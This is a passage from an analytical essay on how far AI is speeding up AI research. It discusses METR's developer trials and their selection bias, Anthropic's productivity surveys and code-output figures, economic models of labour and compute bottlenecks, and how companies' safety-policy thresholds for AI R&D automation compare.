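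The trend is more reliable, because an error that affects all the horizons equally leaves their growth rate unchanged. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the newest models would have made more progress than the trend suggests.

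### Tasks where a program cannot keep score

Models did worse on METR's tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

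METR designs evaluations as part of its work, so its staff were well placed to judge the first task, though they may also have high standards. The result counts less against the models if the same researchers would have called few of their colleagues' early proposals useful.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a trial's conclusion about people's value could still depend on whether its tasks are easy or hard to score. Chan and colleagues expect mixed teams to do best on long, ambiguous problems, and AI alone to do best on well-defined work that many agents can do at once. A trial could show that people add nothing if it included only code optimisation, or that they are indispensable if it included only evaluation design. Real AI research includes both kinds of task, in proportions that nobody has measured well, so a trial should report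 results for each kind separately instead of one average.

### Fifty-two times as fast

Anthropic gives every new model the same optimisation problem. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

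The 52x figure depends heavily on how slow the starting code was. If someone had already tripled its speed with an obvious change before the test, the same final programs would score about 17x for Mythos Preview and 1.3x for the human. Anthropic warns against reading the multiple as a speed-up in real training, where engineers have usually already made the obvious changes.

Comparing the two final programs avoids this problem, because the model's program runs 13 times as fast as the human's whatever the starting point. That is a very large lead on this kind of task, and less than a year earlier Opus 4 was slightly behind the human.

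The test falls short of the experimental design above, though. The human figure is a single reference point with a range of times, and Anthropic does not give a matching time or cost for the models. People might also get well past 4x with a week instead of a day. That is unlikely to close a 13-fold gap, but it means the size of the gap is not a meaningful measure of productivity.

There was also no mixed arm. A researcher using Mythos Preview might reach 52x without contributing anything, 60x by pointing out something the model had missed, or 30x by insisting on a familiar approach. Only the last two cases would matter for whether people still add value, and the published numbers are compatible with all three.

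### The 2025 trial with open-source developers

METR's best-known trial compared how developers did with and without AI on their normal work instead of set problems. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, including the machine-learning libraries scikit-learn and Hugging Face Transformers. The developers supplied 246 issues, such as bugs to fix, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one.

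When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool they liked or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could not use even automatic code completion when AI was not allowed.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to Becker, economists and machine-learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by roughly 40%. The developers had expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and even after the study they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

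Becker at first suspected a fault in the experiment, since the developers were always free to ignore the AI. METR's researchers watched many hours of screen recordings to find out where the time went. Some developers seemed too optimistic about AI and kept using it where it wasn't helping. The developers also had about five years of experience on their projects on average and often already knew how to solve the problem, so explaining it to an AI could take longer than typing the answer.

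Unreliable help can easily waste more time than it saves. Suppose a developer can fix a bug by hand in 60 minutes, while writing instructions for an AI takes 10 minutes and checking its work takes 20. The fix then takes 30 minutes if the AI's work is good, but 90 if it is bad and the developer has to start again by hand.

| Chance that the AI's fix is good | Average time with AI |
|---|---|
| 20% | 78 minutes |
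| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 42 minutes |

When the AI solves 50% of the bugs, it saves no time. Becker guesses that AI may have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers can accept its suggestions without much checking. He also points out that handing one task to the AI can slow down the next. If the second task depends on how the first was done, the developer has to study the AI's solution first.

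The result applies to a narrow group. The participants were among the leading contributors to projects averaging more than a million lines of code, and Becker thinks AI did help him on smaller projects that he knew less well. The sample was also small, at sixteen people. They earned the same hourly rate however fast they worked, so they had little financial reason to hurry, although Becker saw no sign in the recordings that this mattered.

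The trial is too old to show how AI affects developers now. Its most lasting finding is probably the gap between developers' perceived and actual speed, which is a reason to be cautious about using surveys in place of trials.

### What happened when METR tried again

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part, and the trial covered more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February and explained why it did not trust them.

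| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Newly recruited developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

At face value, the returning developers went from clearly slower with AI to probably faster. But neither of the later intervals excludes zero, and the returning group had only ten people.

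The bigger problem was selection bias in both developers and tasks. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, so the people who relied on it most did not take part. Of the participants, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

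If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, METR will underestimate how much time AI saves. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. If AI saves 1 hour on each of six tasks and 9 hours on each of the other four, it cuts the total from 100 hours to 58, a saving of 42%. But if the developer submits only the first six, for fear of having to do one of the other four without AI, METR would measure a saving of 10%.

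Random assignment cannot fix this, because the developer decides which tasks to submit before they are randomized. The estimate may be right for the tasks in the trial and still be far too low for the developer's work as a whole. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this bias.

The argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would help with most. If their ranking were no better than chance, the missing tasks would be like the others and the estimate would be about right. Developers in the first trial were badly wrong about whether AI helped at all, but they could have overestimated its benefit on every task and still ranked the tasks in roughly the right order, which is enough to cause the bias.

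Some developers also abandoned tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those assigned tasks. This probably biases the result the same way. If people give up on the tasks that take longest by hand, working without AI looks faster than it is, because only the quicker tasks get finished.

Other problems could push the estimate in either direction. Developers who ran several agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some wrote code of a different quality with AI, or more tests and documentation. Because the estimate measures only time, it would miss the benefit of better tests and count time saved by writing worse code as a gain.

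METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the benefit, and that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though it could not say by how much. It noted that only a minority of developers and tasks seemed to be missing, which limits the bias, but it expected the problem to get worse as AI improved. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. Higher pay might bring them back, but the time AI saves on a 20-hour task is worth a lot to developers with work to finish.

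### Designs that keep the best tasks in

The simplest remedy is to give every participant the same task, so that nobody can hold back the tasks where AI helps most. In February, METR listed such fixed-task experiments among its plans. They are less realistic because the task is new to everyone, so participants lack the deep familiarity that seems to have mattered in 2025.

People could still refuse to take part because they might be assigned to the group without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published on 30 November, avoids this by giving everyone AI and randomising which model they get. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (code that gives a trained model further training). Some used Claude Fable 5 and the others used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach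 the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

This compares two mixed teams, so the 1.8 measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one, not of AI over no AI. Experimenters could in principle multiply the results of several such comparisons. If people with Opus 4.6 were twice as fast on the same task as people with no AI, people with Fable 5 would be about 3.6 times as fast as people with no AI. However, each comparison adds its own error, and one of them still needs people who are willing to work without AI.

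The pilot also counts only active human time, so if Fable 5 runs experiments for three hours while its user is away, the pilot leaves out those hours. This makes sense for a company whose scarcest resource is its researchers, but less sense for one that is short of chips. Neither mixed team's result shows whether the people in it helped, because Fable 5 might have done as well on its own.

Another of METR's options is to randomise developers rather than tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, since they would know in advance that the same rule applies to all of them. But people who dislike working without AI would have even more reason not to take part, and the experiment would need far more participants. In the first trial, METR could compare each developer's tasks with AI to the same developer's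 tasks without it. Randomising 16 developers would mean comparing eight people with eight others, and two unusually fast developers in the same group could decide the result.

METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay. Someone who would never give up AI for six months of work might do so for two days. Short experiments suit fixed tasks and are probably the most practical way to recruit participants for a human-only arm.

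A trial on real work could reduce the bias by drawing tasks from an existing list, such as every open issue in a project, before the developers know about the experiment. The developers could still decline tasks, but the experimenters would know which ones. The experimenters could then ask how long each declined task would have taken with and without AI, and work out how much leaving those tasks out could change the result.

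### What a full trial would need

None of these experiments is a full three-arm trial on frontier AI research. RE-Bench and Anthropic's optimisation test have no mixed arm, METR's developer trials have no AI-only arm, and its November pilot has no human-only arm. Chan and colleagues reviewed the field in March, listed only related studies, and called for more comparisons between AI alone and mixed teams. A company could have run a full trial without publishing it.

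Paying people accounts for much of the cost of these comparisons. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an article on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time. This would easily cost more than $1 million, or more than $310 an hour, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

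A three-arm trial is expensive because two of its arms need people and detecting a small difference takes many attempts. In the earlier example, the arms scored 50, 60 and 55. If scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 15 points, the trial needs about 140 attempts per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the 5% significance level. At $310 an hour, the two arms with people would cost about $700,000 for eight-hour tasks and $2.8 million for 32-hour tasks.

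Detecting the 10-point difference between AI alone and humans alone would take only a quarter as many attempts. A trial can therefore be large enough to show whether AI outperforms people but too small to show whether adding people still improves on AI alone. A company would need the second result to know whether it still needs people for the task.

Chips can cost as much as people once the tasks resemble frontier research. Each agent in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method had 3,000 chip-hours. Giving the same amount to 420 attempts, at $2 per chip-hour, would cost about $2.5 million. The total is still tiny beside a large AI company's research budget, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, but finding enough people may be. The trial needs researchers who are good enough to represent the company's own, and taking part keeps them from their usual work.

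The choice of participants could change the result a good deal. Weaker researchers would make AI look better and might also gain more from its help. Chan and colleagues therefore want every trial's report to include how skilled the participants were. They also suggest including tasks from both safety and capabilities research, to see whether AI helps more with one than the other.

A company could save money by adding arms to existing comparisons. Where people have already attempted a task, running AI on it costs very little. The arm with mixed teams is expensive, and experimenters would have to repeat it for every new generation of models, because people may work quite differently with a better agent. They could reuse the human-only results as long as the tasks stayed secret and the participants were comparable.

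METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so the horizon of the best models would roughly triple in the six months it might take to recruit people, run the trial and score the results. A finding that mixed teams beat AI alone could therefore be out of date by the time it was published. The opposite finding would probably last longer, unless people learned to work better with the newer models.

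## From faster researchers to faster progress

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as fast, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both numbers could be right. Much of the time AI saves is on tasks of little value, and even a large labour uplift raises the pace of progress by much less, because progress also depends on compute. Estimates of the labour uplift needed to double the pace range from about 5x to about 40x.

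### Speed and value in surveys

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. They reported a median speed-up of 3x from AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians were between 1.4x and 2x.

The two kinds of answer can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose AI lets a researcher do core research twice as fast and build data dashboards 20 times as fast, but a dashboard is worth only a tenth as much as core research that would take the same time without AI. If the researcher splits each week evenly between the two, a week's work would have taken 11 weeks without AI (1 for the research and 10 for the dashboards). But it is worth only as much as two weeks of core research done without AI. The researcher could truthfully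 report a speed-up of 11x or a gain in value of 2x.

People find value hard to estimate. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. Someone who answers "two months" for one month's work should also answer "half", but the two sets of answers differed noticeably.

The largest answers looked exaggerated. METR examined the seven people who gave at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in METR's 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

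Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. LessWrong user wunan quotes a thread by Hjalmar Wijk about the figures Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5.

| When | Model | Who answered | Reported gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier survey | Several Claude models | Engineers and researchers | 50% | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2x, mean over 3x | wunan |
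| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Fewer than 20 staff | Median 2x, mean 2.5x | Todd |
| March 2026 | Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Median 4x | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | Best internal model | Staff voting with emoji on Slack | Average about 12x | Brinsa |

The rows are not directly comparable, because both the questions and the people changed. In March, Anthropic asked how much more people produced on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the dashboards. In October, staff voted on how much faster they did their own work, which probably includes the dashboards. If so, part of the rise from 4x to 12x came from the change in the question.

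With fewer than 20 people, a single answer can also change the mean a lot. If one person out of 16 says 8x instead of 2x, the mean rises by almost 0.4.

### What the critics want to know

Redwood Research objected in April that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the 4x figure meant. It distinguishes four quantities that people might call a fourfold gain:

- Everyone at the company could work four times as fast at everything, without AI. This is the labour uplift.
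- The company could have four times as many people, without AI. This would be worth much less, since people have to coordinate and some work can't be divided.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This includes any low-value tasks that people took on because AI made them easy.
- AI does three-quarters of the work, by some way of counting.

Redwood Research guessed that the labour uplift in April was about 1.55x, and thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat below 4x but found the overall claim plausible. Todd was also sceptical that the uplift was so large, and noted that such a survey is biased towards the people who use AI most.

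Company surveys can also make AI look weaker than it is. Anthropic's February risk report relied on 16 employees' answers about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 45% had to give the same answer. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* adds that the survey referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up with the five people whose answers implied more risk, and they might have felt pressure to revise them. METR had no evidence of strong pressure, but also questioning people who gave reassuring answers would have been safer.

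The critics' remedies are fairly easy to carry out. METR recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, how much more value other employees produce with AI, since people in these roles already have to decide what AI is worth to the company. Redwood Research would rather survey a few employees who understand exactly what labour uplift means than a representative sample who don't.

Records of people's work can replace part of a survey. In February, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff. A model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. This method doesn't rely on people's own sense of how fast they work, but low-value tasks are still a problem, and it covers only work done with Claude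 Code. The analyst therefore treats the result as a soft upper limit on each person's labour uplift.

### Eight times as much code

Measurements of how much code AI writes don't depend on anyone's impressions, but they do depend on which code is included. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. The share was closer to 90% when all useful code was included, even scripts that people run once. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code.

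For labour uplift, total output matters more than AI's share of it. Code merged per contributor was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Kwa asks how much more research eight times as much code would produce. His model treats a researcher's output *Y* as a combination of code *C* and everything else *E*, such as thinking, writing and meetings:

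*Y* = [β*C*^ρ + (1 − β)*E*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be half. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace the other. If σ is 0, they are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. If σ is very large, they are like butter and margarine. Economists call this a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution, because σ stays the same however much of each input there is. When σ is exactly 1, it becomes the simpler Cobb-Douglas function, *Y* = *C*^β × *E*^(1−β). This is the model behind the labour uplift of 2.8 in the first section.

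For other values of σ, Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in the most productive way. If AI makes them *g* times as fast at coding and no faster at anything else, the labour uplift *U* and the increase in code *M* are

*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1)

For example, if σ = 2, the first equation gives *U* = (*g* + 1)/2, so the second gives *M* = 2*g*²/(*g* + 1). *M* is then 8 when *g* is about 4.8, which makes *U* about 2.9. Researchers produce eight times as much code because they code about 4.8 times as fast and also spend more of their time on it.

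| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift barely changes because two effects cancel out. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people move away from coding as it gets faster, so AI must have made coding extremely fast to produce an eightfold increase in code. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough, but people benefit more from it. The effects nearly cancel here because eightfold happens to be close to *e*², or about 7.4, the growth in code output at which the cancellation is most complete. The same method would give a less certain answer for a 50-fold increase.

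Using the table, Anthropic could roughly estimate σ by measuring how much time its researchers now spend coding.

This model rules out strict bottlenecks. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, as in the first section's formula for a researcher working alone, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. An eightfold increase therefore means that people are writing code they would not have written before, or that the same work now takes more lines.

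AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes are costly. When Kwa allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

### What the extra code is worth

Kwa's largest worry is that AI writes more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 developer trial, ten developers had some tasks where they could use AI and some where they couldn't, and they added about 1.8 times as much code when they could (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code has grown wordier by the same factor, the real increase is 4.4x instead of 8x, and the labour uplift is between 1.8x and 2.1x.

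He doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of 2. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and later models don't seem much wordier, so most of the growth from 2.5x to 8x must have another cause.

The rest of the code might be worth little. Someone at METR redid a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check, which nobody would have done by hand. The CES function already includes diminishing returns to extra code, but people may write more than is useful because working with AI is fun or managers notice it.

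Together, these problems can bring the uplift well below 2x. If Anthropic's code were 1.5 times as wordy and half of the remainder were worthless, the real increase would be 2.7x and the uplift only about 1.6x, close to Redwood Research's guess. The uplift could also be higher than Kwa's figures, because he assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also increased other output by 30%, the uplift would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5x therefore seems reasonable for the second quarter, but his method can't rule out 1.6x.

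### How much faster the models improve

Redwood Research converts labour uplift into progress in two steps. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a 4x labour uplift with the same compute makes research about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). But research on algorithms accounts for only about two-thirds of progress, and the growth of training compute for the other third. The overall pace is therefore

(2/3) × 2.15 + 1/3

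or a little over 1.75 times the old one.

Kwa says that a labour uplift of about 3.5x would double the speed of AI R&D, but he means only the first step, the speed of the research itself. By Redwood Research's figures, doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift of about 5.3x, because research would have to go 2.5 times as fast to make up for the third of progress that doesn't speed up.

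Cotra's calculation works in the opposite direction, from METR's estimate of a doubled pace of progress to the labour uplift behind it. For example, if training compute and efficiency each used to grow 4x a year and compute still does, efficiency must now grow 64x a year (4 × 4 × 4) to double the overall pace. That is three years of its old progress in one.

If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute stays on its old trend, researchers need an uplift of 3², or 9x, to triple the pace at which efficiency improves.

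Cotra's 9x and Redwood Research's 5.3x follow from the same kind of model with slightly different assumptions. Other reasonable assumptions give much larger differences:

| Importance of labour (exponent) | Uplift needed if efficiency was half of progress | Uplift needed if it was two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.8x | 3.7x |
| 0.55 | 7.4x | 5.3x |
| 0.5 | 9x | 6.3x |
| 0.3 | 39x | 21x |

Redwood Research considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. It also reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, doubling the speed of progress takes an uplift of about 8x. Anthropic wrote in April that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or 40x if the observed uplift was the survey's 4x. By Redwood Research's formula, a 40x labour uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic may have meant that the uplift reported in its survey would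 have to reach 40x, which is a different claim if the answers mostly reflect how fast people feel.

The 12x that staff reported only weakly supports Cotra's final estimate of about 10x, because they may have been counting low-value tasks. For example, the researcher with the dashboards would report 11x even though their labour uplift is only about 2x.

Code counts give a lower figure. If Anthropic's code output kept growing as fast as it did between the first and second quarters, it would be about 15 times the old level by the fourth quarter, and the labour uplift from code would be about 3.9x. By Redwood Research's formula, that would make progress 1.74 times as fast. Based on METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues had estimated that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The agreement is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code and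 that the growth continued. But the calculation shows that METR's finding doesn't require a tenfold uplift.

More experiment compute could reduce the required uplift further. If Anthropic had tripled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, as Tadepalli's argument suggests it had reason to do, a labour uplift of 3x would be enough to triple the pace of efficiency improvements in Cotra's model. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, but if it was already doing so before AI helped much, that growth is part of the old trend and doesn't reduce the required uplift.

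### If researchers can't do without chips

All these calculations use the Cobb-Douglas function, in which enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the more general CES function, with research compute and labour as inputs instead of code and other work. Here σ measures how well thinking can replace experiments, so Kwa's results for the σ between code and other work don't apply.

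If σ is below 1, compute caps the pace of research, however many researchers there are and however fast they think. The table assumes that labour and compute start equally important. It shows the labour uplift needed to triple the pace of efficiency improvements, as in Cotra's example, and the fastest possible pace with unlimited labour.

| σ | ρ | Uplift needed to triple the pace | Fastest possible pace |
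|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9x | No limit |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 12x | 32x |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 22x | 6x |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 42x | 4x |
| 0.5 | −1 | Impossible | 2x |

Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argue that labour and compute may well be poor substitutes. They point to US manufacturing, where one estimate of σ between labour and capital is 0.7. If σ between labour and compute is similarly low, better software could speed up its own development only briefly before compute became the bottleneck. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research.

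Whitfill and Wu tried to provide one, but their two estimates were far apart. One difficulty is that such estimates rely on what companies pay for researchers and chips, and those prices may not reflect how much each contributes to research.

Running AI researchers also takes compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the amount of AI labour is the inference compute divided by the compute needed to run one AI researcher. A company with a fixed number of chips therefore has to take some away from experiments to get more AI labour, unless its models come to need less compute to run.

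Tom Davidson replies to Erdil and Barnett in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* A software intelligence explosion means AI improving its own software faster and faster without more hardware. He thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, for several reasons:

- Manufacturing estimates describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would go six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.
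- Over longer periods, people find new ways of working that use the plentiful input better, and estimates of σ rise. A company with millions of fast AI researchers might reorganise within weeks.
- Research needs experiments, and better algorithms make experiments cheaper. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.
- A low σ implies limits that he finds implausible. With ρ at −0.4, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make progress only six times as fast as today, although they could design much better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones.

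The third point matters because it challenges the assumption that compute is fixed. A sceptic could answer that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, and that this number doesn't rise when efficiency improves. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so companies could run fewer such experiments each year, yet progress didn't slow down. This is a good argument that the number of large experiments doesn't strictly limit progress, but it doesn't show that small experiments are enough, since some methods help much more at larger scales.

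One commenter on Davidson's article thinks both sides misuse the function, since its predictions depend on the starting point. The commenter imagines a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of the speed of a normal employee. Someone there could assume that labour and compute were equally important and conclude, with ρ at about −0.4, that billions of superintelligences would make progress only a few times faster than Bob. Real AI companies already progress far faster than Bob would. The limits in the table therefore depend on the assumption that compute and labour matter equally today.

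AI researchers tend to regard compute as a serious constraint. Most of those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that the time experiments take to run would be the main limit on progress if thinking became abundant. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. METR foresaw no such bottleneck at Anthropic over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

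METR's estimate of the pace is too imprecise to determine σ. If efficiency is improving three times as fast as before and experiment compute is on its old trend, σ can't be as low as 0.5 under the table's assumptions. But if the overall pace is only 1.3 times the old one, which METR also considers plausible, efficiency would have to improve only 1.6 times as fast, and a 4x uplift would be enough for that even with σ at 0.5.

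For uplifts of around 10x, a ρ of −0.2 gives nearly the same result as Cobb-Douglas. Davidson expects the two to diverge widely only when AI provides at least 100,000 times as much research labour as people do. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. If ρ is −0.4, though, the limit already matters at today's uplifts.

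### As ideas get harder to find

The estimates so far assume that a given labour uplift produces a fixed pace of progress. Cotra's final estimate of 10x also accounts for the easiest improvements running out sooner when progress is faster. Companies used to keep up with the growing difficulty by hiring people and buying chips, but that isn't enough at a faster pace.

The labour uplift needed to sustain faster progress can grow quickly. Suppose research input, meaning labour and experiment compute combined, previously had to double every year to keep efficiency improving at a steady rate. If efficiency now improves 2.5 times as fast, research input has to double 2.5 times a year. Hiring and new chips still provide one doubling, so AI has to provide the other 1.5. Because labour makes up half of the input, labour uplift has to double three times a year, an eightfold rise. An uplift of 6.25x,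 just enough to reach the new pace, would have to grow to about 10.5x within three months to maintain it.

In this example, a constant uplift would give only a temporary speed-up. The figures reported by Anthropic's staff tripled between March and October, a rate of about 6.6x a year. If the true labour uplift had grown that fast, it would have been almost, but not quite, enough to sustain the new pace. Staff can therefore report ever larger gains without progress accelerating.

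Whether the speed-up compounds depends on how much efficiency each extra unit of research buys. Suppose a company's chips are fixed, AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose also that each doubling of research input has produced two doublings of efficiency. The outcome then depends on how much labour counts:

- If labour were the only input, doubling the AI researchers would double efficiency twice. That would provide four times as many researchers, and each round would be larger than the last.
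- If labour counts for half, doubling the researchers raises research input by only half a doubling, which doubles efficiency once. Progress then continues at a steady rate without speeding up.
- If labour counts for less than half, or if chips become more of a bottleneck as AI researchers multiply, progress slows down.

Forethought compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. It concluded that software is probably improving faster than effort is growing, and that the feedback loop could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns even with fixed computing power. This measure of effort leaves out the rapid growth in compute used for experiments. If some of the past improvement came from that extra compute, the same researchers with a fixed number of chips would have achieved less.

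In a later model, Forethought assumed that fully automating AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to further research.

Those returns are uncertain because the historical rate of efficiency progress is uncertain. If research input doubled every year while efficiency grew 4x a year, each doubling of input produced two doublings of efficiency. If efficiency grew only 1.6x a year, as Gundlach measured in the NanoGPT speedrun, each doubling of input produced about two-thirds of a doubling, and the feedback loop would fade even if labour were the only input. At Ho's overall estimate of 10x a year, each doubling of input produced more than three doublings, and the loop would speed up even if labour counted for only a third.

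## Company thresholds, disclosure and outside checks

Whether AI has doubled the pace of a company's research matters for safety policy and regulation as well as for forecasts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that names levels of AI R&D automation at which their models would need stronger safeguards. Chan and colleagues mention decisions for governments, such as what companies should have to report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and how to adjust regulatory thresholds to the actual pace of automation.

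*Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026, explains that faster AI progress could lead sooner to models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Faster progress could also leave too little time to measure what new models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards.

### What each threshold measures

Since March 2025, Anthropic has had separate thresholds for AI that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, contains the current definition of dramatic acceleration. As Cotra paraphrases it, the definition requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and that AI, rather than faster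 growth in compute or other inputs, be a plausible cause.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework define their levels differently. Companies revise these policies often, so these definitions may have changed since.

| Policy | Level | What it takes to reach it | What a company would have to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Dramatic acceleration | Progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI | Acceleration and its cause |
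| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | As much help as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Labour uplift |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI against human researchers, or acceleration |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Acceleration and its cause |
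| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | AI-only against human-only teams |

A company could pass OpenAI's High level well before Anthropic's threshold, and Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's Critical level. The High level, an extra engineer for every researcher, would at most roughly double a company's labour. By the Redwood Research formula in the previous section, that would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold, a doubled pace, takes a labour uplift of about 5.3x, and the Critical level, a fivefold pace, takes about 34x. These conversions are rough, but no plausible exponent in the formula would make the levels equivalent.

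Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially". Its October finding of no significant acceleration was just as vague, so an outsider can't tell whether research moving 1.3 times as fast as before would have counted as significant.

Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop development. The first version of Anthropic's policy promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. That analysis, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers the heavily revised policy of February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's share offering plans that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

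### About to cross, or already across

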